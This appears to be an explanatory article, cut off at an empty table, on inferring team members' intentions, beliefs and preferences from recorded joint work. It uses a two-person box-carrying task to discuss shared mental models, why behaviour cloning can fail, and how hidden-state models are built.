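# Inferring the intentions, beliefs and preferences of team members from demonstrations of joint work

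## What it means to infer a teammate's mental state

Inferring mental states from joint work means estimating what team members intended, believed and preferred from a record of what they did. The record usually includes positions, objects and actions at each step, but not the reasons for those actions. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and the psychology of teams study this problem for uses such as debriefing surgical teams, warning people that they are working to different plans, and building robots that can work beside a person. Most methods are probabilistic. They model how someone with a given intention would act, then infer the intention from the observed actions.

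The difficulty shows in a small task where Alice and Rob must carry three heavy boxes to a truck as fast as they can. At each time step, each of them moves in one of four directions, tries to pick up or put down a box, or does nothing. A box moves only if both have hold of it and go the same way. The order of the boxes hardly matters, but the two must agree on which to move next. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) uses a version with a flag as the destination, in which both members see the whole floor. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with three boxes and a truck, gives each member a limited view and does not let them talk. In that version, a run ends when the last box reaches the truck or after 150 steps, and the team's reward is 150 minus the step at which the run ends.

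An observer can see every move but not what anyone is thinking. Alice steps left, toward two of the boxes, so the observer can't tell from that step alone which one she is heading for.

### The terms, on the box task

A *demonstration* records one run of the task as the sequence of task states s (where the people and boxes are) and of both members' actions a. The *hidden state* x, also called the latent state, is whatever in a member's mind affects their actions and is missing from the recording.

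An *intention* is the target a member is pursuing at a given moment, such as the top-left box or, once the two teammates have lifted it, the truck. A *belief* is what a member takes to be true. Alice may believe that Rob is coming to the top-left box when, out of her sight, he has turned towards another, and she will act on that belief even though it is false. A *preference* lasts longer than an intention. If Alice tends to start with the farthest box in every run, or likes to follow more than lead, she still has that tendency after a box is delivered and her intention to fetch it has ended. Published work uses these terms more loosely. For example, Seo and Unhelkar describe Alice's current target as a latent preference, although she may change it at any step.

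When Alice heads for the top-left box and Rob for the bottom-left one, they have *misaligned intentions*, and each arrives at a box that one person cannot lift.

A member's *policy*, π(a | s, x), gives the probability that they take action a in task state s when their hidden state is x. In an invented example, Alice stands to the right of the two left-hand boxes, midway between them. If she wants the top-left box, she steps up with probability 0.5, steps left with probability 0.4 and does something else with probability 0.1. If she wants the bottom-left box, she steps down with probability 0.5, steps left with probability 0.4 and does something else with probability 0.1. A step left is equally likely under both intentions, so an observer learns nothing from it about which box she wants. A step up is at least five times as likely if she wants the top-left box as if she wants the bottom-left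 one.

People also change their minds, and the *intention dynamics*, T(x′ | s, x, a, s′), give the probability that a member with intention x moves to intention x′ after the team's actions a have turned state s into state s′. For example, Alice might keep her target with probability 0.95 while Rob walks beside her and 0.7 once he turns away. The policy and the intention dynamics together make up the *behaviour model*. Seo and Unhelkar add a starting distribution over hidden states and assume that the next hidden state depends only on the latest step. If Alice gives way after Rob has ignored her three times, she breaks that assumption, unless the modeller includes the number of times he has ignored her in x.

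The work consists of inference, which uses a behaviour model to estimate x at each step of a demonstration, and learning, which estimates the behaviour model itself from many demonstrations.

### Shared mental models in team research

Psychologists were studying the mental states of team members well before anyone wrote such a state as x. A *mental model* is a person's organised understanding of a system, which they use to explain it and to predict what it will do next. Around 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the idea to teams, to explain how expert crews coordinate smoothly without talking. *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) set out the account that most later work draws on. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a shared mental model as knowledge that members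 hold in common about the task (goals, procedures, equipment, likely actions) and about the team (roles, norms, who is good at what). On this account, understanding the work alike lets members predict one another, which causes them to coordinate with less talk and perform better.

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) tested the claim on 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models of the task and of the team later worked together better and performed better. The quality of their teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between model similarity and performance.

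Researchers commonly use paired ratings to score how similar teammates' mental models are. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a study of 96 student pairs playing a flight game, each player rated all 28 pairings of eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The similarity score was the correlation between the two partners' ratings. In the box task, three concepts would give three pairings. If Alice rates them 7, 2 and 4 and Rob rates them 6, 3 and 2, the correlation is about 0.80, and a researcher would call their models similar.

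Interviews are the main alternative. The researcher asks members to describe the task in their own words and then codes the answers for concepts and the links between them. Members can mention concepts that are not on any prepared list, but the coding depends on the researcher's judgement, and members who name different concepts are hard to compare.

Findings about shared mental models depend on how researchers measure them. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 groups. Similarity of mental models correlated with the quality of teamwork at .27 when researchers used similarity ratings, at .17 with concept maps or card sorting, and at −.05 with questionnaires that asked for agreement with statements. The last figure averages five studies with widely varying results. Similarity correlated with better team performance under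 every method, though to differing degrees. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that predicting teamwork requires measuring how a person's knowledge is organised as well as what it contains. The term "shared mental model" also seems to have referred to somewhat different quantities in different studies. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes shared mental models as quite difficult to measure objectively.

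The observer could not use any of these instruments to learn which box Alice wanted at step 12. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, object that team assessments come after the event, too late to prevent an error in a time-critical task. The flight-game players gave their ratings earlier, after practice and before the scored mission, but the researcher still gets only one reading per session. Mental models change slowly, but an intention can change in a single step, so one reading can miss it. The reading also concerns only general knowledge. Alice and Rob can score 0.80 and still walk to different boxes, because a shared view of how the task works does not determine which of three equally good boxes each will choose next.

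Asking more often helps up to a point. In one established technique, researchers pause a simulation now and then to ask the operator about the current situation. A surgical team cannot stop for that. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a review by Andrews and colleagues (2022), also points out that asking can steer a person's attention and so alter the mental model under study. The review identifies only two sources of information about a mental model, the person's own introspection and inference from behaviour. Introspection is not fully reliable. Behaviour also reflects workload, stress and fatigue, but it can be observed continuously without taking up the team's time, so the methods that follow rely on it.

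### Analyst, coach and teammate

How hard the inference is depends on who makes it and when the answer is due.

An analyst works after the task, with the complete recording. If Alice moves left at step 12 and lifts the top-left box at step 20, the analyst can use the lift to interpret the earlier move. The analyst needs to work out what each member was pursuing at each point in the run and where the two members' goals diverged, and has time to compute this and ask Alice whether it is right.

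A coach watches the team as it works but does none of the work. In the system of Seo, Han and colleagues, the coach sees the entire floor, though Alice and Rob do not. It must infer each member's current intention without seeing later actions, predict where those intentions will lead, and estimate its own uncertainty, since every interruption takes up the team's time.

Seo, Shah and colleagues used simulation to measure how much accuracy their algorithm loses when it has to detect a misunderstanding from only the early part of a task. In one scenario, a surgeon asks for protamine, a drug that reverses blood thinning after heart surgery. The surgeon expects the trainee anaesthetist to give it in small doses, but the trainee may wrongly think that the team wants it all at once. The two had different understandings in 155 of the 300 simulated runs. With the full recording, the algorithm identified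 every case, because the dose shows what the trainee understood. With only the steps up to the surgeon's request, before any drug was given, it identified 119 of the 155 (76.8%) and was right in 66.3% of all runs.

Those two percentages imply about 65 false alarms among the 145 runs in which surgeon and trainee agreed. A program that always raised the alarm would catch all 155 disagreements and be right 52% of the time, so the 76.8% means little on its own. Seo, Shah and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less where a missed error can kill, which is reasonable for a single operation. But if a coach interrupts nearly half of the teams that are doing nothing wrong, they may soon start to ignore it. The simulation also made the task easier by giving the algorithm the exact policies that had generated the data.

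In a second scenario, a nurse fetches either sutures or a scalpel. The algorithm can detect that a colleague has asked for something, but not what they asked for. It identified 98.5% of the misunderstandings from full recordings of about 30 steps, and 75.9% from 7 steps.

A teammate has the least information and has to act on it. Rob may lose sight of Alice and must then guess her target from where she was last heading. He often doesn't need to know her exact target. If both of her likely targets lie to the left, he can go left and decide between them later. His own moves are also evidence to her. If he walks plainly towards one box, she may choose it too. Unlike an analyst studying the recording, a teammate therefore partly shapes the intention he is trying to estimate.

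### Recovering a policy or recovering a reward

*Imitation learning* recovers the policy by estimating the probability of each action in each task state from demonstrated state-action pairs. For a team, the learner estimates one policy per member. It does not have to try actions itself, which matters where a bad trial could hurt someone. In the standard form, the recording contains everything the policy depends on. When the policy also depends on intentions, the learner has to estimate π(a | s, x) without seeing x in most or all of the data. Seo and Unhelkar built their Bayesian Team Imitation Learner to solve this problem. The learned policy predicts what Alice will do in situations like the recorded ones, but it does not by itself explain what she is trying to achieve.

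*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward, meaning a numerical score for outcomes, that would make the observed behaviour sensible. A typical algorithm proposes a reward, computes how someone pursuing it would act, compares that with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. Suppose Alice keeps passing the nearest box to start with one beside the truck. Finishing time alone may not explain this, but a reward that also penalises long carries early in the run might. A reward can carry over to a new floor plan, where a table of recorded habits is of little use. However, the method relies on an assumption about how well people pursue what they value, so Alice's clumsiness can look like an unusual preference. In the box task, the experimenters set the team's reward, so only each member's own preferences remain to be estimated.

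### When one of the team is an AI

In the experiments of Seo, Han and colleagues, Alice was a human participant and Rob was a robot. The researchers computed Rob's policy in advance with a standard planning method and wrote his intention dynamics by hand, so only Alice's half of the behaviour model had to be learned. The observer can read Rob's current target from his program and has to make inferences only about Alice. Without access to the program, as when another company built the agent, an observer may have to treat the agent much like a person.

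Alice cannot see Rob's target, just as the observer cannot see hers, so she forms beliefs about him as they work. If she decides after two runs that he always goes to the nearest box, she may start going there too. Her actions then change even though her preferences have not, and a behaviour model that leaves out her beliefs about Rob will average her earlier and later behaviour. Because her actions depend on what she believes about her teammate, demonstrations recorded with one robot may be a poor guide to how she would work with another.

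Andrews and colleagues treat people and AI as forming models of each other. Lindley and colleagues find that work on explaining AI systems to their users often covers only how the person learns about the system, which keeps no model of the person. They also caution that an agent's "understanding" is shorthand for the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. A programmer can print out the variable that holds Rob's intention, but Alice's intention has to be estimated.

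## Why copying observed actions can fail

An analyst who wants to know what Alice was trying to do has to model her intentions. Someone who only wants to predict her next move, or to build a robot that works as she does, can choose whether to model them. Modeling hidden states such as intentions requires labels, computation and assumptions, so the first decision is whether a program can instead copy what people did.

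The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. If there are few enough states to list, counting gives the probability of each action. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s), where N(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the demonstrations and N(s, a) is the number of times the team member took action a there. If Alice was at the same starting point in 40 runs and stepped left in 20 of them, her clone steps left there with probability 0.5. In a state that never occurs in the demonstrations, the clone picks each action with equal probability. For larger tasks, a neural network estimates the same probabilities and has to extrapolate from similar states when a state is unfamiliar.

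### Separate copies that do not fit together

Suppose Alice and Rob start midway between two boxes. In the demonstrations they always go to the same box, the left one in half the runs and the right one in the other half, perhaps because they agreed on it before the recording began. A programmer then clones each of them separately. Each clone goes left half the time, as its original did, but the two clones choose independently, so they go to different boxes in about half the runs.

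| First moves | Demonstrations | Separate clones |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both right | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One left, one right | 0 | 0.50 |

The clones set off for different boxes in half the runs because cloning each member separately discards the correlation between their choices. More demonstrations would not help, since each clone already has the right probabilities for its own member. With three equally popular boxes, the clones would choose different boxes two times in three. Game theorists call a set of policies a *product policy* if the team members act independently in each state. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) points out that learning each member's policy independently always gives a product policy.

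One repair is to clone the pair as a unit. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) analyses joint behaviour cloning, in which the learner estimates the probability of each combination of actions, so "Alice left, Rob right" gets probability zero. But one program must then draw the combination and tell both members what to do, which works for two robots on a single controller but not if Alice is a person. Another repair is to add the agreed box as a hidden state x. Given x, each member's move is certain, and the model reproduces the demonstrations exactly. The programmer can then see what the two members have to agree on, but the model does not make them arrive at the same x.

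Watching the partner is sometimes enough to solve the problem. If Alice moves a moment before Rob and he can see her, the state he acts in already includes her step to the left. In the demonstrations Rob always went left from that state, so his clone does too. If they move at the same time, half the runs begin with one a step to the left and the other a step to the right, which never happens in the demonstrations. The clones can recover only if they have learned from somewhere who should give way. If each independently switches sides with probability 0.5 whenever they are apart, they need two more steps on average to agree. If both give way more often, with probability 0.9, exactly one switches only 18% of the time, so they need between five and six steps on average. In the limited-view version of the task, they may lose sight of each other and never recover.

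### When an imitator's own moves count as evidence

While Alice is the one moving, a clone that sees the last few moves predicts her better than one that sees only the current positions. Which box she wants is hidden, but her recent moves are good evidence of it. Problems start when the clone acts for itself, because the moves in its memory are then its own.

Suppose Alice starts by choosing the left or right box with equal probability, then makes each move towards it with probability 0.8. Two successive moves go the same way with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so a clone trained on her recordings predicts that a left move will follow a left move 68% of the time. When the clone acts, it has no intention to guide it, so it makes its first move at random and repeats that move with probability 0.68. If it keeps moving left, it becomes more likely to continue left, with probability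 0.76 after two left moves and 0.79 after three.

This does no harm if either box was acceptable and Alice just picked one, because the clone, like her, picks one and mostly sticks to it. But suppose a dispatcher told Alice over a headset which box was urgent, and the clone has no headset. Alice moves towards the urgent box 80% of the time, but the clone does so only 50% of the time, because its first move is unrelated to the instruction and its later moves follow from the first.

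Recorded actions look the same whether x stands for a fact or a choice, so someone has to decide which it is using other information. The decision matters because the fix for the first case causes a failure in the second. A clone that ignores its own past moves no longer treats them as evidence for the wrong box, but it also never settles on a box. Its odds stay at 50:50, and successive moves agree only half the time. Where the choice was free, the clone keeps switching between two boxes when either would have been fine.

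*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out the harmful case. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model of these demonstrations correctly learns that whichever box the demonstrator opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box itself without being told where the prize is, it picks at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the true probability is one half.

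Copying can fail when an imitator treats its own actions as evidence about a hidden fact that only the demonstrator knew. When the demonstrator takes action a and then sees outcome o, the probability of a hidden fact θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). The factor P(a | θ) is included because the demonstrator knew θ when choosing a. An imitator that chose without knowing θ must drop this factor and learn only from the outcome. In causal inference, the imitator's action is called an *intervention*, a value set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes.

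Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms. The demonstrator pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the imitator begins by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. If it keeps the middle factor, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, because the pull counts as stronger evidence than the loss. Without that factor, the probability falls to 8%. The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each calculation. With the faulty one, which keeps the factor, the imitator settled on a wrong arm in two runs. With the corrected one, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three. Six runs illustrate the effect but are too few to show how often it happens.

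Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied this failure more thoroughly in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They used a similar five-armed task, varied the reliability of the demonstrator and of the feedback, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps. Over part of the range, the imitator that treated its own actions as the demonstrator's chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, however much feedback indicated that the arm was wrong, so it was right one time in five. They call this *latching*, and cite reports of self-driving systems that repeat their last steering, braking or accelerating action.

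The arithmetic above suggests why a small change in either setting could switch the imitator from success to failure. In the example of Ortega and colleagues, pulling arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to the arm that really is best, by 6, and a loss multiplies them by only 1/3. If the feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a loss would multiply them by 1/19 and the imitator would soon switch arms. A more careful demonstrator makes the problem worse because the imitator then gives more weight to its own first action. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning worked over a wider range of feedback when the demonstrator made more mistakes.

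### When interactive training helps

Both groups recommend letting the learner act during training. In DAgger, an established algorithm of this kind, the learner carries out the task, an expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Ortega and colleagues propose much the same procedure, called "counterfactual teaching". The expert must know the hidden fact. In the box task, this would mean running the clone, stopping it now and then, and asking someone who heard the dispatcher where they would go next. The clone's first move would then no longer predict the right answer, so the clone would learn to ignore that move and look for clues elsewhere.

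Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive learners can match the expert's average performance over a long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. In their five-armed task, interactive training worked except when the feedback was right exactly half the time and so carried no information. The bound on the long-run shortfall depends on the error that remains at the end for interactive learners, but on the sum of all errors for behaviour cloning, including those at the start of the run, when the learner knew least. A learner does not strictly need an expert on call, because it can also practise in the real task or a simulator and adjust until its behaviour statistically matches the demonstrations.

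They also tested this on simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew. In one task, the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the cloned policy the last five time steps made it perform worse on average. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with enough training, DAgger with memory predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it.

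Collecting more recordings does not solve the problem. If a demonstrator went left and the clone, practising on that recording, goes right, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another run that began with a step to the right cannot fill the gap, because its demonstrator may have had a different instruction. Ortega and colleagues stress that this remains true even if the data contain every possible sequence, and conclude that a learner with only recordings needs explicit assumptions about the hidden causes. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses such assumptions. In one of its examples, a learner that has only video copies a driver who reacts to car horns. Given a diagram of what influences what, which a person must supply, the paper's algorithm determines whether imitation is possible and, if so, which policy achieves it.

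### Matching the score without matching the response

Even if the clones overcome these problems and score as well as the people they copied, the score covers only what happens while everyone behaves as in the demonstrations. Suppose Alice and Rob always took the near box first and finished at step 60, for a reward of 90, and their clones do the same. Rob's clone is then paired with a person who heads for the far box. The real Rob would have turned and followed, finishing at step 65 for a reward of 85. The demonstrations contain no such situation, so the clone may wait beside the near box until time runs out, for a reward of 0.

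Tang and colleagues separate the two questions. They consider a mediator that recommends an action to each member, as a navigation app does to drivers. The *value gap* is the most any member loses when everybody follows the learned recommendations instead of the expert's. *Regret* is the most any member could gain by departing from the recommendations, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's. They split the gain from a departure under the learner into the difference in value between the learner's and the expert's responses to it, the gain it would have brought under the expert, and the value gap. For the person who heads for the far box, the sum is (0 − 85) + (85 − 90) + (90 − 90) = −90. The value gap is zero, and 85 of the 90 lost comes from the difference in response.

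In one constructed game, the learner matches the expert perfectly, down to the frequency of every action in every state, yet the regret gap still grows in proportion to the length of the task. If one member departs from the plan at the first step, the group enters a state that the demonstrators never reached. Even unlimited demonstrations would not show what the expert would have recommended there.

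Regret is poorly suited to a team that shares one reward. The person who walks to the far box loses reward by doing so, so regret is not positive even though the clone has failed badly. Tang and colleagues designed the measure for members with interests of their own. Suppose Alice likes to begin with the far box and the real Rob would have held out for the near one. A clone of Rob that gives way rewards her for departing from the plan. For a cooperative team, the useful part of the result is the reason behind it, which is that demonstrations do not show how members would act in situations that good teamwork avoids.

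Tang and colleagues show that if the learner's average error is ε and the task lasts H steps, joint behaviour cloning keeps the value gap within a constant multiple of εH². No such guarantee exists for the regret gap unless the demonstrators visit every state with at least some probability β. Even then, the bound contains the factor 1/β, which is 1,000 if the demonstrators spend a thousandth of their time in the rarest state. Two algorithms remove this factor. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that would become common if a member deviated, and BLADES queries the expert about what to do after each possible deviation. Tang and colleagues left practical versions of both to future work.

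Later theory has mostly strengthened the case that copying can fail. Freihaut and colleagues study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and measure the *Nash gap*, which is zero when neither player can gain by changing policy alone. They prove that for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, there is a game in which the gap stays constant however many demonstrations there are, even if the learner knows exactly how actions change the state. For behaviour cloning, their bound on the gap is proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations and C measures how much more often a player who exploits the clone would reach a state than the demonstrators did. If C doubles, keeping the same bound takes four times as many demonstrations, and C is infinite if the exploiting player would reach a state the demonstrators never entered.

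Querying experts removes the obstacle but may take many queries. Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms, whose bounds on the number of queries grow as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁸, where ε is now the tolerated gap. Halving ε multiplies these bounds by 16 and 256. The second algorithm does not need a separate routine for working out the best way to exploit a policy.

Bergerault and colleagues find that exact copying is safe if the demonstrators visit every state and the learner matches their actions as well as their positions. In their cooperative example, a learned policy visits every state as often as the demonstrators do but earns −1 per step on average instead of 2/3, so matching tracked positions alone is not enough. They also find that the Nash gap shrinks with the cloning error if each demonstrator has a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. That result will seldom help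 with coordination, because going to the left box is best for Alice only if Rob goes there too, and two equally good boxes give two equilibria.

A model that includes intentions also lacks data on states that nobody recorded. It can still predict what Rob will do in those states by using a rule such as "Rob joins Alice at whichever box he thinks she wants", but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the rule.

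### When the scene shows the intention

Avoiding these failures doesn't require a hidden-state model if the current scene already shows what each member intends. Ortega and colleagues expect the harm from self-generated evidence to be negligible when observations are informative enough. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar assumption in *Learning to Assist*, the strongest recent case for copying. They train *vision-language-action models* to help a person assemble things. These models are large networks that take camera images and a written command and output robot movements.

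A policy trained to copy observed actions averages over the person's intention z. The probability it gives to an action a after observation o is the sum, over all intentions, of π(a | o, z) × P(z | o). If an outstretched hand makes it 98% likely that the person wants the screwdriver, this average is almost the same as the policy for that intention, and the network doesn't need to represent z separately. If Alice is standing midway between two boxes, P(z | o) is 50:50, and the policy chooses at random between the actions suited to each box.

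Xu and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, with one person seated at the table and another steering the robot arm. In one task, the robot had to pick a block to match the person's. In the other, it had to detect whether the person was fitting the seat or the back of a small chair, then hand over the right screwdriver and bolts. They compared π0.5, a model that other researchers had pretrained on general robot tasks, with a network trained only on the task at hand. They ran each model ten times per task with a partner who was not in the training data. At normal speed, π0.5 completed every step of both tasks without a reset, averaging 71 seconds for the block task and 121 seconds for the chair task. The other network completed 95% of the block task and 50% of the chair task. It completed the chair task in only one of the two assembly orders, although the training data were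 balanced between them, so averaging over intentions did not work for every network.

Copying was weakest on timing. Both networks output 16 movements at a time, or 1.6 seconds at the recorded speed. A training example that starts while the robot is waiting may therefore include the start of a handover, which the demonstrator made only after the person reached out. Because the scene at the start of the example doesn't show what the person will want a second later, the robot learns that waiting sometimes turns into reaching and may offer the tool too soon. Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage*. They left π0.5 holding an object beside an idle person for five minutes, eight times per setting. It made an average of 0.1 premature handovers per trial when it carried out 4 movements before looking again, and 2.8 when it carried out all 16.

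The remedy keeps the trained network unchanged. The program samples candidate movements, favours those that stay near the places where the demonstrators waited, and pulls the arm towards the nearest of these places. With 16 candidates at a time, premature handovers fell to zero. In a separate test, the robot's average reaction time rose from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

Sixteen participants then built a radio with the robot, once with 4 movements at a time and once with 12 plus the remedy. All of them finished both times. With 12 and the remedy, the robot made more small mistakes and bumped people's hands more often (0.5 times per participant against 0.06), but the work went faster, fewer runs needed a reset, and 11 of the 16 participants preferred this setup. In another test on the radio task, models trained on 20 demonstrations handled objects without error, but reliable handovers needed up to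 60 demonstrations.

These are good results for a method with no explicit intentions, but they do not show that intentions are unnecessary in general. Xu and colleagues did not compare their models with one that infers intentions, and they acknowledge that a single observation was enough to reveal intent in all three tasks. One observation is not always enough, because an early step towards two boxes in the same direction does not reveal which one a team member is heading for.

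### When plain copying is enough

For someone who needs actions and not explanations, behaviour cloning is a reasonable choice if all of these hold:

- The current observation shows what each member is pursuing, or the members' choices do not have to fit together. Otherwise, one program chooses for everybody, or members can see each other's moves in time and the demonstrations include recoveries from a mismatch.
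- Any information that the demonstrators had and the imitator lacks makes no difference to which action is right. If it does, the imitator can find it out during the task and can train interactively.
- Future partners will behave much like the recorded ones, or the demonstrations cover the situations that other partners would create.
- The timing of an action does not depend on a signal that the person has yet to give, or the robot checks for the signal often enough to wait for it.

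## Deciding what the hidden state contains

If copying is not enough, the modeller must next decide what the hidden state x represents. It could be Alice's current target, her habits, her guess about Rob's target, or several of these together. Each addition lets the model explain more behaviour but requires more data to learn. The best choice depends partly on what the team members can see, so the modeller describes the task first.

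### What each member can see

If every member sees the whole task, the usual description is a *multi-agent Markov decision process*. Seo and Unhelkar write it as (n, S, A, T, R, γ), where n is the number of members, S is the set of task states and A is the set of joint actions. In the box task, two members with six actions each have 36 joint actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into s′, and R(s, a) is the reward the team receives for taking a in s. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts about 0.61 times as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

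In such a task, a program could work out the best joint policy before anyone moves. If Alice and Rob both followed it, they would never head for different boxes. Seo and Unhelkar list reasons why real teams don't achieve this coordination: members cannot compute such a policy, have not agreed on one in advance, make mistakes in carrying it out, or have different preferences. The hidden state represents these causes.

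If each member sees only part of the task, the description becomes a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, which adds the set of observations each member can receive and the probability of each observation given the task state and the team's actions. In *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023) give the example of a police officer and a firefighter who have to rescue people from several places during a flood. Either can clear the city hall or the campsite alone, but repairing each of the two broken bridges takes both of them. Each sees the other only when close by or at a landmark, so if they choose different bridges, neither can see the mistake.

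A coach may see more than the team members do. If the modeller lets Alice's policy depend on everything the coach can see, the modeller will infer that she ignored Rob when she actually couldn't see him.

Memory also matters when a member's view is limited. Suppose Alice sees Rob turn right and then loses sight of him. Two steps later, her view is the same as if he had turned left, but she has reason to act differently. Seo and colleagues' general definition for the flood task lets a member's policy depend on the whole task history. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) uses the shorter form π(a | o, x), where o is the member's current observation. In this form, Alice's intention can still carry some memory, because she may change her target when Rob turns right and keep the new one after he is out of sight. The modeller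 has to include anything else she remembers in x.

### The Agent Markov Model

Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, describe one agent's behaviour with the *Agent Markov Model*. Seo and Unhelkar extend it to teams by giving each member a model with four parts:

- X is the set of values that the hidden state can take. For the box task, they use five intentions: three places to pick up a box and two places to put one down.
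- b(x) is the starting distribution. If Alice has no favourite box, she begins with each of the three pick-up points as her target with probability 1/3.
- T(x′ | s, x, a, s′) gives the intention dynamics.
- π(a | s, x) is the policy.

Multiplying these terms gives the probability of a stretch of behaviour. Suppose Alice starts out wanting the top-left box (1/3), steps left (0.4), keeps her target (0.95) and then steps up (0.5). Leaving out the task's own transition probabilities, the probability of that sequence is 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.063. The model doesn't require her to pursue her target efficiently, so it can represent someone who wanders.

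In the team version, each member's intention changes independently of the other's, given the task state and the actions. Alice and Rob can therefore influence each other only through what they do. If they talk and the recording has no sound, both may change targets at the same step for no visible reason. A model that gives each of them a 0.05 chance of changing assigns a probability of 0.0025 to both changing at once. The modeller can fix this by recording speech as an action, which Seo and Unhelkar left to future work in 2022.

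The two versions by Seo and Unhelkar also differ in what can change a member's intention. In the 2022 version, the change can depend on the full task state before and after a step and on everyone's actions. In the 2025 version, it depends on the member's own current observation and previous intention, so Alice can respond to Rob's turning away only if it affects what she sees. The later version is more realistic when her view is limited.

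The original model has a single hidden variable. *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with several, such as a goal, a belief, trust in a machine and workload. In its first example, a pedestrian walking to a bus has a preferred bus stop, left or right, and a preferred side of the road, which the model represents as separate variables. Alice's x could similarly hold a current target that changes and a fixed tendency to follow.

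### Types, roles, plans, intentions and beliefs

The simplest hidden state is a fixed type for each person. The pedestrian has one of four types, since each of her two preferences can take two values. Because her type never changes, every step she takes is evidence about it. But if Alice gives up on one box and goes to another, a model with only fixed types has to treat part of her path as noise.

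A role is a position in the team that different people can fill. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) used tracking data from 45 professional soccer matches to learn how defenders move. The players varied from one sequence to the next, so a program had to identify who was playing left defender before it could learn how a left defender moves. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns each player's path to a role, trains one policy per role, and uses the paths those policies produce to improve its model of the roles.

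The researchers measured how much inferring roles helps in a game where four predators must surround a prey on a grid. Each demonstrator always approached from its own side, but the learner had no labels showing which demonstrator took which side. The demonstrators failed to catch the prey in 2% of test games and took 18.3 steps on average. Policies trained with inferred roles failed in 8% and took 22 steps when they succeeded. Policies trained with arbitrary role labels failed in 70% and took 42 steps, even though the researchers made their game easier by having the prey move last.

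In the predator game, these roles are fixed for the whole run. In soccer, each player's path is assigned to one policy, but the role model lets a player switch roles partway through. Policies for the less consistent roles generally imitated the players less accurately, so a single role seems to suit some positions better than others. Later papers, including both by Seo and Unhelkar, nevertheless describe these roles as fixed for the whole run.

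The hidden state can also be a single plan shared by the whole team. Seo and Unhelkar attribute this approach to Wang and colleagues (2021) and Ivanovic and colleagues (2018). It suits a team whose leader calls out the next target. But it cannot represent Alice heading for one box and Rob for another, so it cannot be used to detect misaligned intentions.

Both papers by Seo and Unhelkar give each member a separate, changing intention, which can represent this. Whether different intentions are a mistake depends on the task. In their 2025 example, a team has work to do at two conveyor belts. If two people go to the same belt, the other is left unattended, so the members should have different intentions, unlike in the box task.

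Beliefs help explain why someone chose a target or a way of reaching it, which intentions alone do not. In the surgical simulation by Seo, Shah and colleagues, the surgeon and trainee both wanted the patient to have protamine, but the trainee could have a wrong belief about how to give it. Other actions depend on a belief about a teammate's intention, such as Alice waiting beside a box because she expects Rob to come. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) includes beliefs of this kind by having an agent keep probabilities over both the state of the world and models of the other agents.

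The last choice is to let a neural network learn what x represents, so nobody has to list the intentions first. The network learns to summarise a style of behaviour as a short list of numbers, called a strategy vector, and to generate actions from it. Seo and Unhelkar object in their 2025 paper that some of these methods keep the hidden state fixed during a run, and that others learn one that is hard to match to subtasks. If Alice's vector is (0.3, −1.2), an analyst may be able to use it to predict her next move well but not to work out which box she wanted.

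| Hidden state | Can express | Cannot express | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
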